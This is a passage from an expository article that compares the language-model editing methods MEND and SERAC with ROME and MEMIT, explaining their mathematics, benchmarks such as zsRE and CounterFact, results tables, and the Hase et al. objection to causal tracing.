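# Eric Mitchell's model editors MEND and SERAC compared with ROME and MEMIT

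## What it means to edit a language model

Model editing is the practice of changing one thing that a trained language model outputs, such as an outdated fact, without retraining the model and without disturbing its other answers. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, motivate it with a model trained in 2019 that still prefers Theresa May to Boris Johnson as the prime minister of the UK. The example was realistic. In a Stanford lecture, Mitchell (2022), in *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, showed T5, BART and GPT-3, three widely used models of the time, all answering "Theresa May", GPT-3 as late as November 2021. (Johnson left office in 2022, so the corrected answer has since gone stale too.)

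Retraining a large model to fix one name costs far too much. A cheaper alternative is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training for a few steps on the corrected question and answer alone. This tends to overfit, because many different changes to the model would make "Boris Johnson" the top answer to that question, and the training puts no constraint on any other output. Some changes tie the new name to the exact wording, so that "Who is the UK PM?" still gets Theresa May. Others make the name more likely everywhere, and the model then gives Boris Johnson as the team that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. According to Mitchell's lecture, fine-tuning produces both kinds of error.

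The obvious fixes for fine-tuning help only partly. One is to limit how much it changes the model's internal numbers, but small changes to them can still change the answers a lot. Another is to mix the original training data back in. Mitchell and colleagues found that this protects unrelated answers better, but the correction still carries over poorly to rewordings, and whoever makes the edit needs the whole training set.

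### The parts of the model that editors touch

The language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which recur in the editing experiments, have 48 and 28 blocks respectively. After the last block, a GPT-style model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

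Each block has two main parts. Attention lets the vector at one token draw on the vectors at other tokens (in GPT-style models, only earlier ones). The MLP layer, the feed-forward part, works on each token's vector separately. The block adds both results to the vector it received, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

h(new) = h(old) + a + m,

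where a comes from attention and m from the MLP layer. The MLP layer itself consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The entries of these matrices, like those of the attention part, are the model's weights, and training consists of adjusting them. To know which way to adjust, one computes a gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would grow if that weight grew slightly. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer, so stepping against the gradient makes that answer more likely.

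All the weight editors in this comparison change MLP layers, partly because Mor Geva and colleagues had argued that these layers behave like a memory that looks up a value for a key.

### What should change and what should not

Suppose an edit pairs the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the new answer "Boris Johnson". A good edit must meet all of the following requirements.

| Question put to the edited model | Right answer | What it tests |
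|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Boris Johnson | Reliability |
| Who is the UK PM? | Boris Johnson | Generalization |
| True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM | False | Ripple effects |
| Where is Boris Johnson the PM? | The UK | Ripple effects |
| What team does Messi play for? | As before | Locality |
| Where did Boris Johnson go to university? | As before | Locality, hard case |

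Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization means that it also gives the new answer when someone rewords the prompt. Locality means that its answers to unrelated prompts do not change. Ripple effects are the other answers that ought to change because they follow from the edited fact. These are harder than rewordings because the model often has to work out an answer other than the new name, such as "false" or "the UK". In discussing MEND's limits, Mitchell and colleagues give another example, that a model that has learned of Johnson's appointment should no longer call him a private citizen. The rewordings in their tests could not detect whether the model still does so.

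The edit scope is the set of all inputs whose correct answer an edit changes. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea to model editing in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, and also distinguished easy cases from hard ones. Answering a hard in-scope question requires some reasoning from the edit. A hard out-of-scope question closely resembles the edit but should keep its old answer. The boundary of the scope can be debatable, as in Mitchell's lecture example "Who is the UK deputy PM?", because a new prime minister often does bring a new deputy. Model editors also make mistakes near this boundary. After an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador the president of Mexico, a small T5 model edited with MEND also named him as vice-president.

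Two scores summarize most of this. Edit success is the share of in-scope questions that the edited model answers correctly. Drawdown is the loss of performance on everything outside the scope, so lower is better. Mitchell calculates both for three questions: the original one, its rewording, and the one about Messi. If the edited model answers Johnson to both UK questions and its Messi answer stays the same, edit success is 1 and drawdown is 0. If it answers Johnson only to the original wording, edit success falls to 0.5. If it answers "Boris Johnson" to all three, edit success is 1, but drawdown is also 1. The scores have to be read together, and both depend on which questions the tester includes.

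The research groups use different words for the same criteria. Mitchell's group writes "generality" for generalization. Meng's group writes "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as synonyms, and they do name the same ideas, but the groups can measure them differently. Mitchell and colleagues count an edit as reliable when the new answer is the model's top prediction, whereas Meng and colleagues, on their own dataset, count it as effective when the new answer is only more probable than the old one. Meng's group also tracks fluency. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an edit about Michael Jordan's sport after which the model can only repeat the word "baseball".

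### The rank-one update

MEND and Meng's first editor, ROME, differ a good deal in how they arrive at an edit, but both build the change to a weight matrix out of the same piece. Take two vectors a and b. Their outer product, written abᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢ times bⱼ. It has rank one, meaning that whatever vector one multiplies it by, the result is some multiple of a. Adding it to a weight matrix W gives

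W′ = W + abᵀ, and therefore W′x = Wx + (b · x)a.

The edit adds the same vector a to every output, scaled by b · x, the dot product of b with the input x. This factor is large when x points along b and zero when x is at right angles to b.

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the input vector, which encodes the subject of a fact, and the value is the output vector, which encodes the information stored about that subject. Editing a fact means making its key return a new value.

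For example, suppose a layer's weight matrix W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and the key (1, 0) must now return (3, 0). It currently returns (1, 0), so the edit must add (2, 0) to the output. To do this, the edit adds to W the outer product of (2, 0) and (1, 0), a matrix with a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

| Key | Dot product with (1, 0) | Output before | Output after |
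|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 0.8) |

The edit worked, and the output for the key (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the edited key, is unchanged. But the output for (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the edited key, also changed, by 60 percent as much as the edited key's output, and this was unwanted. Matrices act linearly, and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1), so any matrix that gives the required outputs for those two keys must send (0.6, 0.8) to (1.8, 0.8).

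Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to limit a change's effect on other keys. ROME does this using statistics on the keys that the layer normally receives. But if the model represents Paris and Marseille by similar keys, an edit to Paris is still liable to change its answers about Marseille, while its answer to a question about a submarine will probably stay the same. Questions about similar subjects are therefore a harder test of locality than randomly chosen ones.

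The outer product in MEND comes instead from the gradient. If a layer computes z = Wu from an input u, the weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th entry of z, in proportion to uⱼ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is δᵢuⱼ, where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ. The whole gradient is δuᵀ, an outer product, so ordinary fine-tuning on a single token already makes a rank-one change. MEND replaces the two vectors with better ones. Since an edit usually runs over many tokens, Mitchell and colleagues add up one such update per token, and the total can have a rank in the tens or even around a hundred, whereas ROME's change to its one matrix has rank exactly one.

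### zsRE and CounterFact

Researchers test these editors mostly on two datasets. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began in 2017 as a set of questions generated from templates. A person's occupation, for instance, can become "What is the profession of…?" or "What did… do for a living?". Nicola De Cao and colleagues adapted it to editing in 2021. They reworded questions by translating them into another language and back (backtranslation), and took new answers from the top guesses of a question-answering model, so the new answers are plausible but often false. In one example, the new answer is that the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, a native of Berkeley, California, comes from Addis Ababa. A typical record contains a question about which continent Mount Andrews is on, the new answer "South America", a rewording of the question, and a random question to test locality, in this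 case about a character from the soap opera *EastEnders*.

Meng and colleagues used a version of zsRE whose new answers are true, such as 1958 for the year the Swiss Panzer 58 tank entered service. They had two complaints about the dataset. First, random questions are a poor test for damage, as the two-dimensional example shows. Second, editing is easier when the model already gives the proposed answer a high probability, a weakness of standard tests that Peter Hase and colleagues pointed out in 2021.

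CounterFact, which Meng's group built in response, contains 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false fact to which the model initially assigns a much lower probability than to the true one. In one record, the edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two paraphrases test generalization. Ten other prompts test locality using organizations that really are headquartered in Ankara, such as the airline AnadoluJet and the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the model should still answer "Ankara". Meng's group chose these neighbors, which correspond to the key (0.6, 0.8), because it expected their internal vectors to lie close to that of the edited subject.

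The records also include open-ended prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about what surrounds the university's headquarters. A model that has incorporated the edit should continue it by writing about Glasgow. These prompts are the closest either dataset comes to testing ripple effects, though they test the overall content of the generated text rather than answers to questions with a definite right answer.

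### Five papers, three positions

The papers at the center of the dispute appeared within about fifteen months. MEND came out in October 2021 and ROME in February 2022. Mitchell's group followed with SERAC in June 2022, and Meng's group with MEMIT, which extends the approach of ROME to thousands of edits at once, in October. In January 2023 came the challenge from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

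Mitchell and colleagues train an editor on many example edits so that it learns which inputs each correction should affect. MEND's editor is a hypernetwork, a small network that produces changes to the weights of another network. SERAC is also learned, but it leaves the original model's weights unchanged and stores the corrections in a separate memory.

Meng, Bau and colleagues argue for first locating the layers that recall a fact and then rewriting the weights there. Hase and colleagues agree that ROME and MEMIT edit well, but report that knowing where a fact appears to be stored is almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

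## Mitchell's case for learned editors: MEND and SERAC

Mitchell's group thought the fine-tuning gradient, despite its faults, was a useful starting point for an edit. Their first editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), is trained on tens of thousands of example edits to turn that gradient into a change that also applies to rewordings of the prompt and leaves other answers alone.

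### How MEND makes an edit

To make Boris Johnson the prime minister, MEND runs the question and the new answer through the model and computes the fine-tuning gradient for each weight matrix it may change, keeping it as the two vectors u (the layer's input) and δ (the output gradient). It joins u and δ into one long vector, passes it through a small network, and cuts the result back into two vectors, ũ and δ̃. Their outer product is the new rank-one update. With one such product for each token, the edited matrix is

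W̃ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ,

where α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. The whole edit takes a single step.

An invented example shows why new vectors can help. Suppose the first entry of a layer's input is 1 for every question, and the second is 1 only for questions about British politics. The input is then (1, 1) for the UK question and (1, 0) for the question about Messi's team. An update built on u = (1, 1) changes the output for the Messi question half as much as for the UK question, because the dot products of u with their inputs are 1 and 2. If MEND replaces u with ũ = (0, 1), the dot products become 0 and 1, and the edit no longer changes the output for the Messi question. Directions that all questions share appear in every practice edit, so an editor can learn to avoid them.

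Splitting the gradient also keeps the editor small. The gradient for a d × d matrix has d² entries, or about 100 million in the largest models Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, where d was around 10,000. They calculate that even a linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one update would need 2d³ weights, which is about two trillion for one matrix. The vectors u and δ determine the same gradient with only 2d entries, or about 20,000. MEND also shares one network among all matrices of the same shape, so the MLP layers of a GPT model need only two networks, with small adjustments for each layer.

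For each round of training, MEND draws an edit, a rewording of it, and a random unrelated input from its dataset. It makes the edit, and the loss then scores the edited model on the other two:

L = 0.1 · [−log p_edited(new answer | rewording)] + KL(p_original ‖ p_edited, on the unrelated input).

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the rewording. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Training changes only the editor's weights, so the language model stays unchanged until someone makes a real edit. A single GPU can train the editor in under a day, even for a model with more than 10 billion parameters.

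Mitchell and colleagues begin training with a network that returns its input unchanged, so it starts from the fine-tuning gradient and improves on it. Starting from random weights instead reduced edit success on distilGPT-2, a small text generator, from 0.86 to 0.27. Edit success fell to 0.02 when they left out a step that rescales u and δ, whose sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude.

MEND edits the same layers for every fact, rather than searching for where each fact is stored. In GPT models, it edits the MLP layers of the last three blocks, and in T5, those of the last two blocks of both the encoder and the decoder. Mitchell and colleagues cite Geva's work on MLP layers as memories to support the choice of MLP layers. They also tested editing the attention layers of the same blocks instead, and edit success on GPT-J was 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the MLP layers. They suggest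 that MLP layers may also work better simply because they contain most of the parameters.

### What MEND achieved

The main comparison covered four models that were large for 2021.

| Model | Test | Edit success, fine-tuning | Edit success, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | Continuing a passage | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Continuing a passage | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | zsRE questions | 0.58 | 0.88 |
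| T5-XXL (11 billion) | zsRE questions | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Each edit to a GPT model makes it continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens that distilGPT-2 had generated. The "rewording" is the same passage with up to half cut from the front. The GPT results therefore do not concern facts, and only the T5 models had to answer questions.

MEND's lead over fine-tuning is also much smaller on the larger model of each pair, and on T5-XXL it is two points. Mitchell and colleagues describe MEND as the only approach that effectively edits models of more than 10 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning's edit success of 0.87 on T5-XXL. MEND is still faster at that size, since fine-tuning could take up to 100 steps. It also did less damage to GPT-J, where perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.031 after a MEND edit and by 0.125 after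 fine-tuning. KnowledgeEditor, the earlier hypernetwork by De Cao and colleagues, hardly worked at this scale, with an edit success of 0.04 at best.

To make many edits at once, MEND computes each update separately and adds them up. On BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters, edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.97 for five, 0.89 for 25, 0.78 for 75 and 0.67 for 125. (The paper's text gives 96 percent for 25 edits, but its results table has 0.89.) Over the same range, drawdown rose only from 0.002 to 0.012. The strongest competing method, Editable Neural Networks, which further trains the language model itself to make it easy to edit, had an edit success of 0.11 with 125 edits.

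Mitchell's group worried about errors on inputs closely related to the edit. In one example, they edited a model to name Opel as the maker of the Astra. The edited model still named Ford as the maker of the Mustang and Jeep as the maker of the Wrangler, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. The group attributed these errors to the editor's training, which uses random unrelated inputs and so rarely forces the editor to distinguish an edit from similar facts.

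### From gradients to a memory

Harder practice examples might have fixed this, but by June 2022 Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the gradient itself, which they called "an impoverished signal for model editing". They pointed to evidence that separate parts of a neural network can specialize in different inputs. The gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" describes how to change the weights used for that question, but "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" may depend on other weights, about which the gradient contains little information. An editor that changes weights must also use a single update to determine both which inputs get a new answer and what that answer is.

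Their second editor, SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual model), separates the two tasks. It leaves the original model, which they call the base model, unchanged and adds two small networks and an edit memory that stores each correction as text. One network, the scope classifier, estimates the probability that a new input falls within a stored edit's scope. The other, the counterfactual model, takes an edit and the new input and answers as though the edit were true.

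When a question x arrives, the classifier compares it with every edit in the memory. Let z* be the edit with the highest probability and β that probability. SERAC then returns

- the base model's answer to x, if β < 0.5;
- the counterfactual model's answer to z* and x together, if β ≥ 0.5.

In a conference talk, Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with a memory of three edits, one of which gives Paris Saint-Germain as Messi's club. For the question "Is Messi at Barça?", the classifier selects that edit and the counterfactual model answers "No". For "Why is the sky blue?", no edit scores as high as 0.5, so the base model answers.

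Both networks train on the same kind of dataset as MEND, but separately and without gradients from the base model. The classifier trains on pairs of an edit and an input, labeled 1 if the input is inside the edit's scope and 0 if it is outside. One version of the classifier turns the edit and the input into two vectors and computes the probability as e^(−D), where D is the squared distance between them. An edit applies when this probability is above 0.5, which means D is below about 0.69. Another version uses more compute to process the two texts together with cross-attention. The counterfactual model trains only on inputs inside the scope, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer given the edit and the input.

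Because SERAC is trained without the base model, one trained editor can serve several models. Mitchell and colleagues attached the same editor to T5 models of various sizes and found almost identical scores. The order of the edits also makes no difference, because SERAC stores each one as a separate entry in its memory.

The formula shows two limitations of this design. The counterfactual model receives one edit at a time, so it cannot combine two corrections. And once the classifier marks a question as in scope, the base model's knowledge plays no part in the answer. In the question-answering tests, the counterfactual model was T5-small and the base model was the much larger T5-large. T5-small can identify "Theresa May is the UK PM" as now false, because the edit contains all the information needed. But if someone asks who the new prime minister is married to, the answer has to come from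 T5-small's own knowledge.

### Harder tests

Mitchell's group built three new tests to show what testing with reworded questions misses. One of them, QA-hard, uses the zsRE edits and adds questions that follow from them. After an edit that makes the USS Lawrence a Gearing-class destroyer, the model must answer "false" when asked whether the ship was Paulding-class. QA-hard tests locality with the most similar questions in the dataset, such as one about the class of the USS Sumner.

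The fact-checking test, FC, uses Wikipedia revisions from the first half of 2020, while the model being edited was trained on Wikipedia as of June 2017. Each edit is a sentence of new evidence. For example, after an edit stating that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases as of March 23, the model should accept the claim that the state had fewer than 70 before March 24. Other claims are very similar to an edit, but the model's verdict on them should not change.

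In ConvSent, an edit changes the attitude of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million parameters, towards a topic. The edit specifies the topic and a sentiment, for example "singing in the shower" and "positive", and the chatbot should then express that sentiment about the topic without changing its tone on anything else. Edit success here is the product of two numbers. The first compares the probabilities that the chatbot gives to ready-made positive and negative replies, and equals 0.5 if it has no preference. The second falls below 1 if the chatbot has become less likely to stay on the topic.

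The table gives edit success first and drawdown second. All tests apply ten edits at once, except ConvSent, which applies five.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Lookup | Retrieve and prompt | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.487 / 0.030 | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.986 / 0.009 |
| QA-hard | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.278 / 0.027 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.913 / 0.028 |
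| FC | 0.601 / 0.002 | 0.565 / 0.01 | 0.627 / 0.01 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.877 / 0.051 |
| ConvSent | – | – | 0.506 / 0 | 0.494 / 2.149 | 0.991 / 0 |

(On ConvSent, drawdown is a KL divergence and can exceed 1.)

SERAC has the highest edit success on every task, and on FC and ConvSent the other methods are close to chance. The two baselines in the middle of the table help explain why. Lookup stores the edited questions as vectors and repeats the stored answer when a new question is close enough to one of them. It uses no gradients, and it beats MEND on plain rewordings. But it can never answer "false" when it has stored "Gearing-class destroyer", and on QA-hard it does about as badly as the gradient-based editors. "Retrieve and prompt" keeps SERAC's memory and classifier but puts the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt, and it scores only 0.278 on QA-hard. The base model there was a T5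 fine-tuned to answer questions from memory, which may be why the retrieved edit helped so little. Much of SERAC's gain therefore comes from a model trained specifically to reason from an edit, and not only from avoiding gradients.

The test questions behind SERAC's score of 0.913 are new, but the same automatic rules generated both them and the training questions. SERAC has learned to draw a few kinds of inference very well, but the score does not measure how it would handle other kinds.

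The group also repeated the experiment with many edits on T5-large. With 75 edits at once, SERAC lost almost nothing, while MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success. MEND's earlier result of 0.78 for 75 edits on BART-base came under different conditions. MEND had then been trained on batches of 75, but in the later experiment it was trained on single edits or batches of ten. The later paper also counts every changed answer as drawdown, whereas the earlier one counted only the loss of accuracy. MEND may handle dozens of edits if it has been trained on that many at once, but someone who maintains a model seldom knows the number in advance.

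### Where SERAC fails

Because SERAC has separate parts, Mitchell and colleagues could check which of them makes the mistakes. On the hard in-scope questions of QA-hard, the classifier was right 85.5 percent of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7 percent, so the harder step is recognizing that an edit applies. The classifier did worst on FC, where it wrongly applied an edit to 29 percent of the closely related claims that should have kept their verdict. Many of these edits depend on figures, and a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. A classifier that reads the edit and the input together raised edit success on QA-hard to 0.983. The FC result in the table also uses this classifier, which takes 19 milliseconds per claim instead of 7.

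SERAC also has to be trained on a dataset of example edits before it can make a real one. The dataset must include the right kinds of examples, since a classifier trained only on rewordings can't be expected to recognize an implication. SERAC's memory also grows with every correction. Each edit takes only about 3 kilobytes, so storage is hardly a problem, but a model under constant correction would accumulate edits without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggested, but did not test, emptying the memory from time to time by distillation, which means training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system, corrections included.

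### Mitchell's own assessment

In *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Mitchell compared MEND to correcting a student's beliefs and then sending the student out into the world. He compared SERAC to giving the student a notebook of corrections to consult when a relevant topic comes up. Ten thousand corrections in a notebook stay separate, whereas updates packed into a model's weights start to conflict. In this analogy, distillation moves the notebook's contents into the student's head so that the student can start a new one.

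Mitchell acknowledged that neither editor fully handles the consequences of an edit. If a model is edited to say that Rishi Sunak is prime minister, it should answer a question about the prime minister's children with Sunak's, not Johnson's. He said that MEND "does not do this very well" and that SERAC does so to some extent but is "far from perfect". He named David Bau's group among those working on related approaches. Mitchell also raised the problem of knowing when a model needs an edit, which neither editor addresses. Maintainers relied on their own judgment and user reports, and he thought a widely used model might need hundreds or thousands of updates a day. His group hoped to automate this so that a model could take in new information from the daily news.

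Mitchell wanted editing to change models' attitudes as well as their facts, and in the interview he spoke of updating models as people's values change. His example was a public chatbot that made negative comments about vaccines, a case the ConvSent work had already tested. The edit changed BlenderBot's replies from nearly always negative to positive, though not always coherent. One reply called vaccines a good thing and went on, "i don't agree with them, but i understand why they exist." Mitchell and colleagues had also considered how such a tool could be misused. An oppressive government could require companies to edit their chatbots to produce propaganda on chosen topics, and because SERAC works on new models without retraining, an adversary could attach it to an openly released one with almost no effort.

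By June 2024, Mitchell's emphasis had shifted to preference training. His doctoral dissertation, *From Pre-trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems* (Mitchell, 2024), relies mainly on it to shape how a model behaves. This includes direct preference optimization, a method he helped develop that trains a model directly on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. The dissertation covers editing at the end, mainly as a way to keep a model's beliefs current as the world changes, though it still includes the ConvSent experiments.

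He judges the editors more harshly than he did in the interview. He calls them "relatively crude" and says their ability to update a model with the consequences of a new fact is "extremely limited", so an edited model will probably contradict itself in places. He proposes an editor that, unlike MEND or SERAC, would use search or reasoning to work out what follows from a new fact, then distill those conclusions into the model along with the fact itself.

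## The case for locating the fact first, and Hase et al.'s objection

MEND edits the same late layers for every fact and relies on training to find a good change there. Meng and colleagues wanted to first find the part of the model that recalls a fact. They expected they could then rewrite that part with a short calculation and no training on example edits.

### Causal tracing

The ROME paper locates a fact with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The model should complete this prompt with "Seattle".

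1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the prompt is about. In a similar example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one of the recorded vectors, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

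The indirect effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector makes "Seattle" probable again, that vector carries much of the information needed to produce that answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. They then restored only the MLP contributions or only the attention contributions, across several neighboring layers at a time because one layer contributes little. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 percent for the MLP layers and 1.6 percent for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, where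 an effect was expected. The effect at the subject was a new finding.

A further check supported the role of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. Holding attention fixed did not produce this difference. So the answer seems to depend on a computation in the middle MLP layers that is already complete by the higher layers.

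Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorized properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers then carries the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### ROME: rewriting one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits W, the second matrix of one middle MLP layer, to change the value it returns for one key. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

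ROME first computes a key for the subject, k\*. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token.

Next, ROME searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". It does this by gradient descent on the layer's output vector, without changing the weights. The loss has one term for the probability of "Paris" and another that penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

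Finally ROME inserts the pair:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Wk\* is the value the layer currently returns, so v\* − Wk\* is the change needed. C summarizes the layer's usual keys as the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ turns it away from directions that are common among those keys. The denominator scales the update so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

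The earlier two-dimensional example shows what C does. The edit to the key (1, 0) also changed the output for (0.6, 0.8). If the layer only ever receives those two keys, C⁻¹k\* points along (1, −0.75), whose dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so the unwanted change disappears. The output for (0, 1) moves to (−1.5, 1), but this does no harm if that key never occurs. A real layer receives far more distinct keys than it has dimensions, so ROME can only minimize the total disturbance.

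Because the key represents the subject, the edit works in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change which landmark the model outputs for Seattle, so changing that landmark takes a second edit.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

MEMIT solves for a whole batch of facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of M₁ the new values. The change to a layer's matrix is

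Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁.

R holds the needed changes, one column per fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets the weight of the old memories relative to the new ones. ROME forces its one new pair to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs, so it may store a new fact slightly inaccurately.

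Meng and colleagues chose the layers by tracing GPT-J. The MLP layers mattered up to about layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. The researchers spread the change across layers because of earlier evidence that edits hold up better when the weights change less.

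### From a successful edit to a claim about storage

Meng and colleagues built ROME partly to test their account of how a model stores facts. They applied it at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where both generalization and locality peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. They took this match with the traces as evidence of an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

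That match is between averages over many facts. Tracing and editing could both point to the middle layers on average even if the trace for an individual fact gave no information about where to edit that fact.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared them fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. Many of the traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, among them layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

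(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, though it should be positive if edits work best where the model stores the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised that to 94.8 percent.

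The 94.7 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer they tried except the last. Much of the variance probably comes from failed edits at the last layer, which left little for the tracing results to explain. But the tracing results also added little when the same study scored reworded prompts, where there was much more left to explain. Layer choice explained only 27.9 percent of the variance there, and adding the tracing results raised that to 30.3 percent. The result also held on GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and for the 74 facts whose traces were most concentrated in a few layers.

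Tracing might be more useful for strengthening or deleting a fact the model already has than for inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues tested this with four variants of the editing problem, each using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last column gives the largest gain in explained variance from tracing across the four methods, in percentage points.

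| Editing problem | What the edit must achieve | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | The model answers "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | It gives the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | "Spain" becomes less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | "Spain" becomes more likely still | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | It answers "Spain" despite noise in the subject | 3.2 |

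Fact Forcing resembles causal tracing most closely, since it uses the same noisy input and target answer. Even there, tracing added about 3 points with fine-tuning and only 0.3 with ROME. Fact Forcing also doesn't match a practical need, because nobody needs a model edited to answer noisy prompts.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection concerns which layer to edit for a given fact. Hase and colleagues grant that causal tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better at that token on average. Their results also don't count against ROME's actual practice, since ROME edits the same layer for every fact and doesn't use individual traces.

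Meng and colleagues could also answer with their own conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, edits should succeed across a wide range of layers, wherever the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, but they find it puzzling because later layers need the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Sumu Zhao and colleagues on reordering a model's layers as evidence that the order hardly matters, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

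The conjecture defends the editor but undermines the argument about storage. If an edit succeeds just as well at layers where causal tracing finds little effect, its success at the layer that tracing identifies cannot confirm that the fact was stored there.

Some of the mismatch may come from causal tracing itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location moved from 16 to 12 to 20 as the prompt's wording changed. A measure this unstable would correlate poorly with edit success even if facts had a fixed place. Facts might therefore still have one, but that gives no reason to choose a layer from a single trace.

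Hase and colleagues did not test MEND or SERAC, so their result is not evidence that learned editors are better. Their finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers to edit also does not mean that MEND's late layers are a good choice.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

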